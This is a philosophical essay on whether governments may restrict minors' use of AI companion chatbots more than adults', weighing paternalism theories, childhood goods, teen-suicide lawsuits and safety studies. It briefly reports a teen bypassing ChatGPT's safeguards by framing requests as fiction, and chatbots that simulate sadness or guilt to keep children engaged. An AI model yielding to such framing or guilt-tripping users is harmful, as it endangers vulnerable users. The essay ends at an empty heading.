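Defenders of the capacity argument can apply it consistently, which means restricting some adults and lifting restrictions on some minors. They can instead keep adulthood as the cutoff, but then they need a reason other than capacity.

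Godwin shows how capacity can matter by separating decision-making capacity, the ability to reach a good decision, from executive capacity, the ability to carry it out. Together they make up what this reference calls competence. Her example is three townspeople who will develop diabetes unless they eat less sugar. An official can order them to agree to a new diet or put them on a list of people shops may not sell sweets to, and both measures are humiliating.

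- Townsperson A does not believe that diet has anything to do with diabetes, whatever the evidence. A lacks decision-making capacity here, and the order and the list might both leave A better off.
- Townsperson B accepts the evidence and decides to change but can't resist sweets. B lacks executive capacity. The order would add nothing but humiliation, while the list might help.
- Townsperson C accepts the evidence and stops buying sweets. Either measure would humiliate C for no benefit.

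The same differences exist among people who use an AI companion late at night. One user denies that losing sleep does any harm, another means to stop at midnight but never does, and a third stops at midnight. A nightly cut-off might help the first two, but a lecture on sleep would not help the second, who already agrees with it. A legislator could not tell from these descriptions which user is 15 and which is 35. Godwin accepts that more minors than adults will be like A or B, so paternalism will benefit minors more often. She objects to using a lower standard for a minor who is like B than for an adult who is like B.

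### Can age stand in for capacity?

Godwin rejects the argument that governments use age as a rough substitute for capacity because they cannot test everyone. She replies that governments do test people individually when they want to. They examine drivers, and courts hold hearings before they put an adult under guardianship. She also thinks the argument fails to explain how people feel about cases where the facts are known. Most adults who lose weight by dieting regain it, which suggests that they lack the executive capacity to eat as they intend. Yet hardly anyone would let the state control their meals, even though parents control their children's meals every day.

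The reply is stronger for an AI law than for the physician in Infected Foot. The physician has talked to the patient, but a legislature writes rules for millions of people it will never meet, and a chatbot company usually has only text to go on. Still, age has to be a reasonably accurate substitute for capacity. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) cites a review by the psychologist David Moshman, who found that people over 12 differ greatly in how well they reason and that age explains little of the difference. Franklin-Hall adds that liberals would not let a state restrict basic freedoms by race or sex based on a weak correlation, so they need a special reason to let it do so by age. Parents also know their own children, so they don't need to use age as a substitute.

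Another reply is that capacity matters only up to a threshold, above which everyone has equal authority over their own life. This would explain why a brilliant adult may not run the life of an average one. But anyone who gives this reply must say where the threshold lies and why. A threshold low enough to include nearly all adults will also include many 15-year-olds, and raising it enough to exclude nearly all 15-year-olds will exclude many adults.

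Some philosophers reject premise 1, that the wrong of paternalism depends on the person having special capacities. According to *The Duty Against Paternalism*, liberals should protect freedom as well as autonomy. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children and even animals can be free, and their freedom is worth protecting even when they choose badly. Godwin suggests that the main harm of paternalism may be the humiliation and distress of having one's will overridden, which a minor can feel as sharply as an adult. Adults often laugh at embarrassment in an adolescent that they would take seriously in another adult. She would still allow interference with minors and adults alike when the stakes are high, the imposition is small and the person has probably not thought the matter through, as when someone takes a gun from a person in a suicidal crisis.

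Even if a child lacks some capacity, it also does not follow that just anyone may make the child's decisions. Schroeder defines paternalism as treating people as if one were their parent. He thinks it can be acceptable within committed, forward-looking relationships that help form who the child becomes, and a parent has such a relationship. A legislature has no comparable relationship with any particular 15-year-old, and a company that earns money from the conversations has an even weaker claim to one.

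### Less prudence and less to lose

Grill accepts much of the criticism of the capacity argument. He thinks most children from about age seven have a will that works much like an adult's, so interfering with it needs a justification. He still expects interference to be justified more often for children than for adults.

The first reason is that minors are on average less prudent, so interfering with their choices prevents more harm. Young children can't foresee what will matter to them next year, and adolescents are often overwhelmed by strong feelings they are having for the first time. Grill treats this as a matter of degree. He doubts that foresight improves more between 15 and 20 than between 20 and 35. He also criticises Feinberg's claim that a 15-year-old boy couldn't voluntarily invest in property because he lacks a "full visceral appreciation" of what an irrevocable deal means over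 a lifetime. Grill thinks nobody of any age could meet that standard.

The second reason is that interference harms minors less, because someone without systematic plans has none for the state to disrupt. Roza Terlazzo's *Autonomy and Settling* (2015), as Grill summarises it, makes a related argument. Adults build their identity around the projects they have settled on, so interfering with those projects damages their self-respect and well-being. Settling is less central to a child's identity, so interference harms the child less. If the state banned an AI companion, a 35-year-old who had arranged five years of evenings around it would lose part of a settled life, while a 15-year-old who had downloaded it a few months earlier would lose something they were trying out.

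Terlazzo's argument depends on what a person has settled, which does not always match their age. A 35-year-old who downloaded the same AI companion yesterday has not settled on it either. To protect this user, the argument has to cover the freedom to settle as well as the results of settling. A lonely 15-year-old may have confided in one companion for two years and be more attached to it than most adults are to theirs.

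Grill also notes that minors are more used than adults to being controlled, and feel less stigma when it happens. This is true, but it is a weak ground for policy, because any group that others control for long enough gets used to it. He also warns that many children are oppressed, and that people keep this going by describing children as having no proper will. The form of an AI restriction probably affects stigma more than habit does. A parent who confiscates one adolescent's phone singles out that adolescent, while a ban on AI companions applies to everyone under 18.

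On this approach, the 15-year-old's wish counts against a ban, but it counts less than the 35-year-old's because the ban would probably help the 15-year-old more and harm them less. Both differences shrink steadily with age, so the approach gives no reason for a sudden change at 18.

### The argument from stage of life

Franklin-Hall takes the other way out of the dilemma. He agrees that lesser capacity explains how adults treat young children, but he thinks it does not explain how they treat people aged roughly 14 to 18. He offers a reason for treating this group differently from adults that does not depend on capacity. In his example, a mother admits that her 16-year-old is more mature than her 22-year-old. She still thinks it is permissible to be more paternalistic towards the 16-year-old, and Franklin-Hall believes she can be right.

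His argument begins with a conflict within liberalism. Liberals want nearly every adult to count as an equal, so they set the competence required for running one's own life very low. They also want education to produce much more than that, including self-discipline, wide knowledge and the habit of questioning received beliefs. Most people reach the minimum in their early or middle teens, long before their education is complete. If they gained authority over their own lives at that point, parents and schools would have to give up their authority over them. He calls this the Dilemma of Liberal Education.

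To resolve it, he distinguishes control over particular choices from control over the course of one's life, which he calls "life authorship". A man who has chosen his career and family directs his own life even if advertisers manipulate him and he depends on his morning coffee. Life authorship requires a real opportunity to decide such things as one's work, relationships and values. If the state restricts an adult in these matters, it interrupts a life the adult is already directing, whereas restricting an adolescent for a few years postpones the time when they begin to direct theirs, and everyone involved knows that this time will come. The restriction need not insult the adolescent as an equal, because it does not question their right to run their own life later.

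Mill's reply about incapable adults has the same structure, since he holds that society may educate people for a period and must then stop. A 15-year-old who can't have an AI companion until 18 can still choose one at any time in the following 60 years, whereas a 35-year-old under a permanent ban loses that choice for good.

Franklin-Hall attaches several conditions, and each of them limits what a government may do about AI:

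- The restriction must be likely to benefit the adolescent. If a 15-year-old would do best deciding alone, even by making a mistake and learning from it, the argument gives nobody a reason to interfere.
- It must leave an adequate range of options for adult life. A parent may stop an adolescent from leaving school to become a professional athlete, since many other good lives remain possible. Forcing a pregnant teenager to carry a pregnancy to term might not leave enough.
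- It must respect conscience. People acquire a right not to act against their deepest moral and religious convictions as soon as they are able to have them.
- It assumes a normal lifespan. An adolescent who will die young is not at the beginning of a life in the relevant sense, and should get an adult's freedom sooner.

The Dutch sailor Laura Dekker is a hard case for any such view. At 13 she planned to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone, and she succeeded in January 2012. Joel Anderson and Rutger Claassen discuss the legal case over her plan in *Sailing Alone* (2012). They ask whether society should stop a precocious teenager from taking a risk that it would have to let an adult take, and they call the difficulty of separating childhood from adulthood a "demarcation dilemma". On an argument based on capacity, the authorities should have examined Dekker's seamanship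 and judgement. Franklin-Hall's test gives less weight to how good a sailor she was. She could not postpone the attempt, since the record was for the youngest sailor, but missing it would still have left her many other lives to lead. On his view the authorities could justifiably have stopped her if they had good reason to think that stopping her would be better for her. Her success doesn't settle whether they had such reason, because people sometimes survive bad risks.

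The 15-year-old's case is easier in one way, since no record depends on using an AI companion before 18. But some of what the adolescent wants from it, such as comfort during a miserable year at school, is worth most at the time. Grill holds that children have interests as children, as well as the interests of the adults they will become. Life authorship protects only a person's control over their life as a whole, so someone who relies on it can easily overlook what a child loses while a restriction lasts.

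A critic might also object that equality over a whole life permits too much, since a state could suspend everyone's freedom between the ages of 40 and 45 and still treat all citizens the same over their lives. Franklin-Hall can reply that this would interrupt careers and marriages already under way, but that reply is weaker for a 20-year-old student who has neither. He concedes that the age of majority is largely a convention, which societies may set by what helps young people enter adult life, as long as they leave enough time to start a family and pursue other projects. His argument therefore supports some period of preparation, but it can't show that restrictions on AI companions should last until 18.

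### Competent adolescents in English medical law

English law has treated some competent adolescents differently from adults for decades. Skelton, Forsberg and Black (2021), in *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment*, explain that patients under 16 can consent to treatment if they fully understand what it involves, and that the law presumes 16- and 17-year-olds able to consent. But a parent or a court can consent for any of them, even if they are competent and refuse it.

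*New Publication*, a shorter account by the same philosophers, describes two intelligent 16-year-olds who each need a life-saving blood transfusion. Cynthia's consent is enough for hers to go ahead, but a parent or a court can authorise Nathan's even though he refuses it. If a lack of capacity explained why Nathan can be overruled, Cynthia's consent would be as doubtful as his refusal.

In *Transitional paternalism*, the philosopher Neil Manson defends the arrangement. He thinks adults should withdraw their protection gradually rather than give adolescents full authority in a single step, and that letting adolescents consent but not veto shows their decisions more respect than giving them no authority at all. Skelton and colleagues object that he has not shown why more autonomy is better for adolescents. They also reject the stage-of-life view and instead defend the law by appealing to what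 is good for adolescents. In their view, an adult's good depends mainly on what the adult values, while an adolescent's good depends partly on what the adolescent values and partly on things that are beneficial whether the adolescent values them or not. One such benefit is "shielding", which is freedom from bearing the full weight of one's own decisions.

This would let the physician in Infected Foot tell a younger patient, perhaps a 15-year-old, that they are able to decide but that it is bad for someone their age to bear such a decision alone. The weakness is that many adults would benefit from a safety net too. To justify denying them one, Skelton and colleagues must rely on their claim that adult well-being is mostly subjective, which other philosophers dispute.

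Under the same asymmetry, the 15-year-old could turn on an AI companion's crisis alerts or time limit without asking anyone, but a parent could overrule a decision to turn them off. The 35-year-old could do either. The comparison with medicine is limited because the courts have overridden refusals of treatment to prevent death or grave and lasting injury, a much higher standard than a general worry that an adolescent spends too long talking to software.

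### Making up for a missing ability

The justification for restricting a child depends partly on the adult's purpose. Compensatory paternalism makes up for something the child cannot yet do, as when a parent holds a toddler's hand beside a road. Non-compensatory paternalism also relies on a low estimate of the child's abilities, but it is meant to provide some other benefit. For example, parents can convince a child that Santa Claus is real only because the child can't yet see through the story, but they aren't protecting the child from anything. Compensatory paternalism towards children is usually permissible, while the non-compensatory kind is much harder to justify and sometimes wrong, especially when it leaves the child less prepared for adulthood.

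A rule that stops chatbots from making minors feel guilty for logging off is compensatory, because it makes up for minors' inexperience with manipulation. A nightly cut-off is also compensatory when an adolescent keeps meaning to stop but doesn't. A talking toy that tells a six-year-old it loves them so that they fall asleep happily is non-compensatory, like the Santa Claus story. Banning AI companions to keep adolescents innocent, or to push them towards sport, is also non-compensatory and would need a better defence than adolescents' immaturity.

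If the 15-year-old already recognises manipulation and stops when they intend to, a protective rule doesn't make up for any lack of ability in their case. They can then object that the rule treats them as less able than they are, though not that its purpose is bad.

### Different verdicts on the two users

Most of these views allow some difference in treatment between a typical 15-year-old and a typical 35-year-old, but they diverge when the 15-year-old is more capable. Suppose the 15-year-old understands what an AI companion is, uses it for an hour and goes to bed, while the 35-year-old stays up until four every night and is late for work. The 35-year-old is not in a crisis and no one has deceived them.

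| View | The prudent 15-year-old | The impulsive 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at judging interests or planning, assessed person by person | No special reason to restrict | The same reason to restrict as for an impulsive minor |
| A settled perspective (Schapiro) | May restrict, unless companions already fall within their discretion | Leave free |
| Same capacity, same standard (Godwin) | Treat like a prudent adult | Treat like an impulsive minor |
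| Benefit against burden (Grill) | Leave free, since a ban would do little good | Restrict only if the benefit outweighs a heavy burden |
| Stage of life (Franklin-Hall) | May restrict, but only if it is likely to do them good | Leave free |
| Shielding (Skelton and colleagues) | A parent or court may overrule a seriously harmful choice | Leave free |

A law that bars everyone under 18 but no adults fits Franklin-Hall's view best. Under this view, legislators don't have to believe the false claim that every 15-year-old is less capable than every adult. But they must show that the restriction is likely to benefit adolescents, and a prudent user who loses a harmless hour of conversation may not benefit at all. A government could still defend a general rule if most adolescents benefited and officials had no workable way to exempt the rest. Age would then again substitute for individual assessment,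 but as a rough guide to who benefits rather than to who has authority.

Godwin's dilemma is therefore most damaging to a government that defends its law by saying that adolescents can't control themselves. The impulsive 35-year-old can't either, yet the government doesn't restrict that user. It can be consistent by offering both users the same help, such as a time limit they set themselves, and justifying any remaining difference in treatment by the adolescent's stage of life.

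The views also differ on whether a 15-year-old with a terminal illness should be allowed to keep an AI companion. On Franklin-Hall's view, this user should have an adult's freedom to keep it, because there may be no later chance to choose one. Grill's approach also supports this, since a ban would sacrifice comfort now for the sake of an adult who will probably never exist. On Schapiro's view, the illness makes no direct difference, because it does not by itself give the adolescent a settled perspective.

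## Harm to a person who is still developing

Franklin-Hall would let a government restrict adolescents more than adults only where the restriction is likely to benefit the adolescents. Whether a ban on AI companions would benefit them depends on the harm it prevents, and people use "harm to children" to mean several different things. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that mix these harms together. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and harmed users' critical thinking, and that OpenAI made users dependent by having ChatGPT imitate human emotion.

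An AI companion might injure a 15-year-old on a single night. Over several years, it might damage abilities or values that the teenager is still forming. It might also take away something that belongs to childhood, such as the freedom to play without worrying. Not all of these harms are worse for a 15-year-old than for a 35-year-old.

### Injury, development and childhood

An injury is a harm that someone could describe without mentioning that the victim is growing up. A chatbot that encourages self-harm can injure a user of any age, and a 35-year-old in a crisis hasn't agreed to that any more than a 15-year-old has. Suffering of the same intensity and length is no worse because the person is young. Death differs somewhat, because if both users would otherwise have lived to 80, the 15-year-old loses 65 years and the 35-year-old loses 45. But that difference doesn't justify leaving a chatbot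 that encourages suicide available to adults.

The risk of injury therefore supports treating minors differently from adults mainly if minors are injured more often or have more trouble getting help. It is plausible that they have more trouble getting help, since a 15-year-old usually depends on a parent to arrange and pay for treatment, and may be hiding the problem from that parent. If neither condition holds, the natural response is a safety rule that covers everyone.

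Developmental harm is damage to the abilities, values or relationships that a person is still forming. Suppose a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old each spend three hours a night with an AI companion for two years and see their friends less. The 35-year-old learned long ago how to make up after a quarrel and may now be out of practice, while the 15-year-old may never have learned. Later abilities build on earlier ones, so an adolescent who can't handle disagreement with a friend may find a first relationship or a first job harder, and will live with the consequences for longer than the adult.

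Young people also recover, however. Adolescents change their friends, interests and beliefs quickly, and many who start slowly catch up, whereas a 35-year-old who neglects a marriage or a small child for two years may lose something they can never get back. Developmental harm is worse than the corresponding harm to an adult only if it lasts. If the 15-year-old gives up the companion at 17 and by 20 has friendships and social skills like anyone else's, the companion may have made those two years worse, but it did not damage their development.

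Childhood can also go badly without any lasting damage. A child who never gets to play may still become a capable and contented adult, but that person has missed something. Being young makes this kind of harm worse because the opportunity ends with childhood.

These harms call for different rules. A crisis procedure addresses injury, while limits on long sessions, or on designs that discourage users from seeing other people, address developmental harm. If the worry is a lost childhood, the value of a limit also depends on what the child would do instead, since replacing three hours of chat with three hours of television protects very little.

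### Keeping a child's future open

*The Child's Right to an Open Future* (Feinberg, 1980) gives the best-known account of developmental harm. Adults have rights that children can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion, a career or a spouse. Feinberg thought that children hold these rights "in trust", so parents and the state must preserve them until the child is old enough. Others can violate these rights before then. For example, someone who maims a baby's legs has already violated the baby's right to walk down a street when it is older.

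Feinberg applied this idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He worried that so little schooling would shut the children out of most careers before they could choose one. They would reach adulthood without the education they needed to train as doctors, for example, even though nobody had forbidden them to become doctors.

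An AI companion could narrow a child's future in a similar way. A 15-year-old who gets used to a partner that never disagrees or needs anything might come to find other people unbearable. At 18, friendship, marriage and parenthood would all be legally available but much harder to choose. A ban seems to close off far less, since it ends at 18, but it could still leave some adolescents with fewer real options as adults. A shy adolescent might be using the companion to practise difficult conversations, or a gay adolescent in a hostile town might be using it to think about coming out.

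The main objection to Feinberg is that every upbringing closes options. Parents who speak only English to a child make the child less likely to ever feel at home in Mandarin. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up gymnastics, which would have had to start at the same age, and a child whose parents insist on neither will probably not become a concert violinist or an Olympic gymnast. The philosopher Claudia Mills argues in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003) that parents cannot keep every option open, and that trying to do so may lead a child to sample everything without committing to anything. It is also unclear how anyone would count options to show that one childhood leaves more of them than another.

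The objection works well against Feinberg's strongest claim, that children should enter adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Defenders can adopt a weaker claim instead. Franklin-Hall requires only an adequate range of options, and another version protects abilities that almost every kind of life needs, such as reading, reasoning and getting on with other people. Neither violin lessons nor growing up without an AI companion threatens these abilities. Growing up with a companion would conflict with this version only if it seriously damaged one of them. The idea of an open future therefore describes well what a legislator should protect, but it gives no independent reason to think that companions endanger it.

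### Goods that belong to childhood

Feinberg's argument concerns the adult the child will become. Other philosophers object that childhood is more than preparation for adulthood, and Anca Gheaus holds that it is valuable in itself. In *Educational Goods* (2018), Harry Brighouse and colleagues list some things that make a childhood go well, including purposeless play, naive curiosity, carefreeness and innocence about horrors such as violent death. Luara Ferracioli (2024) defines being carefree as being disposed to experience the world without worry. A carefree child can still have a bad week, as long as worry does not dominate the child's life.

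Gheaus holds that these goods are valuable for adults as well as children. Adults would benefit from more play and less worry, but most have jobs and dependants that get in the way. If she is right, minors differ from adults mainly in having a few years when these goods come easily, and nobody can postpone those years. If a restriction takes any of these goods away, the adolescent suffers a loss, not just the delay that Franklin-Hall describes.

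Some supporters of restrictions appeal to the goods of childhood. Hillman, in *What We Get Wrong About Children and Social Media*, objects to the steady narrowing of what childhood can be, as well as to specific online harms. An AI companion could narrow a childhood by filling evenings when a child would otherwise have been bored and invented a game. A 10-year-old whose companion claims to be sad whenever they log off could also worry about it and feel responsible for looking after it.

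Wareham, in *Childhood, Carefreeness and Social Media*, uses the same goods to oppose the British government's plan to ban under-16s from the main social media platforms. She accepts that fear, constant comparison and social pressure can spoil a childhood. But children also use these platforms to share jokes, make things, listen to music and keep up friendships, so a ban would take away sources of comfort as well as anxiety. Carefreeness is valuable partly because it lets children enjoy these activities.

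Wareham is most concerned about children whose offline lives are already hard, such as those who are disabled, geographically isolated, or gay in a family that disapproves. They may have nowhere else to find recognition. She compares the ban to attempts to preserve innocence by limiting sex education. Such limits withhold uncomfortable facts from children who may not urgently need them, but also from children who need them to recognise abuse. She would rather regulate addictive design and contact with unknown adults than exclude every child.

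Only part of her argument carries over to AI companions. Much of what she values in social media is a culture that children share with one another, and a ban on companions would not remove them from their group chats. Comfort, imaginative play and the chance to explore an identity do carry over. A 13-year-old who spends an evening inventing a kingdom of dragons with a chatbot is playing. An essay from the University of Queensland describes the treehouses and bedrooms that young people turn into places of refuge and imagination. A private chat can be one of these places, but a company built it, may record everything the child says there, and may earn more the longer the child stays.

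The goods of childhood are therefore a stronger reason to change what minors' chatbots do than to take the chatbots away. A rule against chatbots simulating sadness when a child logs off protects carefreeness without restricting imaginative play. A complete ban on these grounds would require evidence that companion chatbots usually displace better play, which they may not do for a child with no friends nearby.

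### Whether later approval can justify a policy

Parents often defend a restriction by saying the child will thank them one day. In his 1972 essay on paternalism, Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent" and described parental restrictions as a wager on what the child will later welcome. The idea is attractive because it defers to the judgement the child will have when older, which deserves more trust. A government could make the same wager by banning AI companions or by allowing them.

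An upbringing shapes the person who later judges it. Suppose twins grow up in different countries. One has an AI companion from the age of 10, still talks to it at 30, and regards it as an oldest friend. The other grows up under a ban, finds the idea of an artificial friend sad, and is glad the state imposed the ban. Each sincerely endorses their own upbringing. If later approval were enough to justify a policy, it would justify both the permission and the ban. It would also justify raising children in a cult, provided they grew up to approve of it. Feinberg noticed a similar circle in the idea of a child's right to an open future, because parents are supposed to promote the fulfilment of the adult their child will become, and that adult is partly their own creation.

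Some people's approval of their own upbringing still counts as evidence. It is stronger evidence when they know the alternative well, for example because they used an AI companion for years and then lived without one. It is also stronger when their upbringing left them able to criticise it and in contact with people who grew up differently.

Disapproval is often more informative than approval, because the upbringing encouraged approval. If the first twin says at 30 that nobody should have given a 10-year-old that companion, they reached this view despite 20 years of attachment. But people can pick up regret from news coverage, or blame a chatbot for disappointments that had other causes. Any survey of later opinion also leaves out those who died.

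Hardly anyone can give this testimony yet. A child who was 10 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 was 14 in November 2026. Even with the testimony, a government would need a standard based on more than people's approval. It could look at whether people who had AI companions as children can form and keep close relationships, can stop using the companion when they want to, and understand what it is. These standards aren't neutral, since somebody might deny that human friendship matters so much. But both twins have reason to care about being able to stop, even if one of them never wants to.

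### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known evidence of harm to minors comes from two American lawsuits over suicides. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died at 14 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to one of the company's chatbots. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial has decided whether the chatbot caused his death. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the federal court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants settled four other cases as well.

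Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be creating a fictional character.

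In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others to be managed together, over the Raines' objection (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

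Chat logs are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote to a particular minor. They can show that a safeguard failed, and a company should fix that failure whether or not it changed the outcome. But they are much weaker evidence that the adolescent would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI's account of Raine's history and his parents' account of the conversations could both be largely true, since a harmful reply is most likely to push someone further if they are already suicidal. Lawsuits also cannot show how common such deaths are, because adolescents who felt better after talking to a chatbot have no reason to sue.

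The cases also do not show that the danger is unique to minors. The coordinated group includes adults such as Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, who are suing over harm to themselves. If a chatbot can cause this kind of harm at any age, the cases support crisis safeguards for everyone more directly than they support a ban for minors.

A law aimed only at dedicated AI companions would not have applied to Raine, who used ChatGPT, or to Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 and whose father is among those suing OpenAI. Habib started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions in 2023, according to The San Francisco Focal. The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and later romanticised death. Habib's father said the family had never worried about the technology.

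### Tests with simulated minors

Researchers can also write to a chatbot as if they were minors and rate its replies, which lets them choose and repeat a situation without putting a real child at risk. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) summarises evaluations that tested companion chatbots on simulated adolescent crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and directed the user to relevant support in only 10%. In a separate 2025 study of conversations between young people and generative AI, even the best moderation system tested missed about one in three risky interactions.

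These results are better evidence of a general defect than any lawsuit, because the researchers did not start from cases that had ended badly. They do not show how many adolescents send such messages or what adolescents do after reading a poor reply. They also cannot justify treating minors differently from adults unless researchers send the same messages while posing as 35-year-olds. If a companion handles an adult's suicidal crisis just as badly, the defect is not specific to young users. The results also become outdated quickly, and tests from 2025 are weak evidence about the later ChatGPT for Teens.

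A test of one message and one reply doesn't capture how people use companion chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers who studied chatbots' answers about suicide listed, as one limitation, that they had not tried the back-and-forth conversations common among younger people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that a chatbot's replies changed over repeated conversations, although they did not study minors. They analysed 386 conversations between 110 people and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, held once a week for four weeks. Over time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, rather than from an outside event, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere, and less likely to challenge what the user said. A referral may be the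 right response to a crisis, but the chatbot is less likely to notice a crisis if it asks fewer questions.

### What young users describe

Tests of a companion's replies can identify a risk of injury, but researchers need to study users to learn whether it affects how they grow up. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed Reddit posts. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to select those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

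The posters described comfort, recognition, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for real relationships. They also described emotional dependence, companions taking the place of people, and disruption to their school and social lives. Some reported that a companion had drifted into romantic or sexual role-play they did not want. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial, which bears directly on carefreeness. A notice that the chatbot is not human may therefore have no effect on the attachment.

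The study can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, then told the model to prioritize passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. Contented users who never post about their companion do not appear. Ages are also uncertain. When the researchers checked the model on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as an adolescent's were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. This check relied on how the posts read, because nobody verified the writers' real ages. Without matching adult posts, the study also can't show whether adolescents feel this guilt more strongly or recover from it more slowly. It does describe in detail what harm and benefit might look like, which other researchers can measure.

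Younger children may misunderstand chatbots in ways that adolescents do not. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025 in which people under 18 used chatbots based on large language models. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human feelings and intentions to things that aren't human. The reviewers identified four features of chatbots that encourage it:

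- a human-like persona
- supportive companionship
- help that adapts to the child
- a non-human form, such as a fantasy character

A rule against human-looking avatars would leave much of the problem unsolved, because coherent conversation is enough to make a character seem alive.

The children in these studies often treated the chatbot as a social partner while knowing that it was a machine. They formed social ties of varying depth with it, tested social boundaries on it, and explained its breakdowns in human terms. Jayathilake and Ma cite a framework, based on Jean Piaget's stages of development, in which the youngest users treat an AI as a social peer, while older children understand what it is for before they understand how it works. In this framework, a malfunction can help a child because it forces them to revise their idea of what the AI is.

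None of this is yet a harm. Children have always talked to dolls and invented friends, and most grow out of it. Unlike a doll, a chatbot replies and remembers, and the company that makes it may have commercial reasons to keep the child talking. Finding out whether those differences change how children later treat people would take longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. Jayathilake and Ma name such research as one of the field's most pressing needs.

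Some studies come closer to observing a developmental effect. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found reports that students who worked with AI "peers" felt less cohesion as a group, and that quieter students asked their teachers fewer questions once AI was available. Practice at asking for help and working with others is part of growing up, so losing it could matter. However, these were classroom systems, not companions, and the effects may disappear when the AI is removed. Saha and colleagues also separated risks that researchers had observed from those that participants feared or researchers expected, and legislators who quote a list of risks should make the same distinction.

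### Following children over time

The long dispute over social media shows the danger of drawing conclusions from correlations too soon. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for an epidemic of mental illness among the young, a claim that Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* treats as the premise of the bans. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that the association between adolescents' well-being and their use of digital technology was tiny, no stronger, in Wareham's summary, than the association with eating a lot of potatoes. This does not refute Haidt, because a tiny average could conceal serious harm to a few adolescents or a mixture of harms and benefits. But even a large association would not prove that social media causes unhappiness, since unhappy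 adolescents may spend more time online, and bullying at school could cause both the unhappiness and the screen time. AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026) reports an Adelaide University study that linked moderate use to better well-being than no use at all, but adolescents without any access may already have been more isolated. Surveys that link chatbot use to loneliness also leave the cause uncertain.

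Long-running studies can separate some of these explanations because they measure the same children repeatedly, so researchers can check whether heavy use tends to come before worse mental health. Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* describes an Australian project that recruited about 1,200 children aged 8 and 9 in 2012. EducationHQ reports that those who later spent two or more hours a day on social media were more likely to have depressive symptoms and poorer well-being than those who spent an hour or less. The increase in risk was small, appeared in both sexes between 12 and 18, and was largest among girls aged 12 and 13. The researchers did not randomly assign social media use, so a change in a child's life, such as falling out with a friend, could have caused both the heavy use and the worse mental health.

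A developmental harm would probably produce a risk that peaks at a particular age, so the finding gives some support to the idea that the same product can do more damage at 12 than at 17. But it is not evidence about AI companions, because these children were about 18 when ChatGPT appeared. The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* reports a survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 that associated an earlier start on social media with more anxiety and depression. The survey does not settle whether timing matters, because children who start early may differ from the others in their families, friends or earlier mental health.

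Researchers would have to recruit minors before they start using AI companions to find out whether the companions cause developmental harm, and measure their friendships and social skills as well as their mood. They would also have to keep following those who stop, because an effect that ends when the use ends is not damage to development. Randomly assigning some willing users to go a few weeks without a companion would help to distinguish the companion's effects from those of earlier loneliness, although it could reveal only short-term effects. Researchers would also need to take the same measurements in adults, because the same hours of use might do as much lasting damage to a 35-year-old.

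## What access gives the young and what they learn by trying

Restricting minors' access to chatbots protects them but also takes something away, and how much they lose depends on why access matters. It can matter because it helps them do something else, such as pass algebra or get through a bad night. It can matter because they have a right to it, even if they use it poorly. It can also matter as practice for adult life, when many of them will use AI whether or not they used it at 15.

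Each of these reasons for giving young people access needs its own kind of support. Losing a chatbot sets back a pupil's algebra only if the chatbot was helping the pupil learn it. A right to look for information doesn't depend on test scores. Practice may be valuable even when an attempt fails, provided the person learns from the failure. Ambrose argues that banning chatbots for all minors would cut them off from beneficial tools, and that argument depends partly on how much good the tools do.

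### Help with schoolwork

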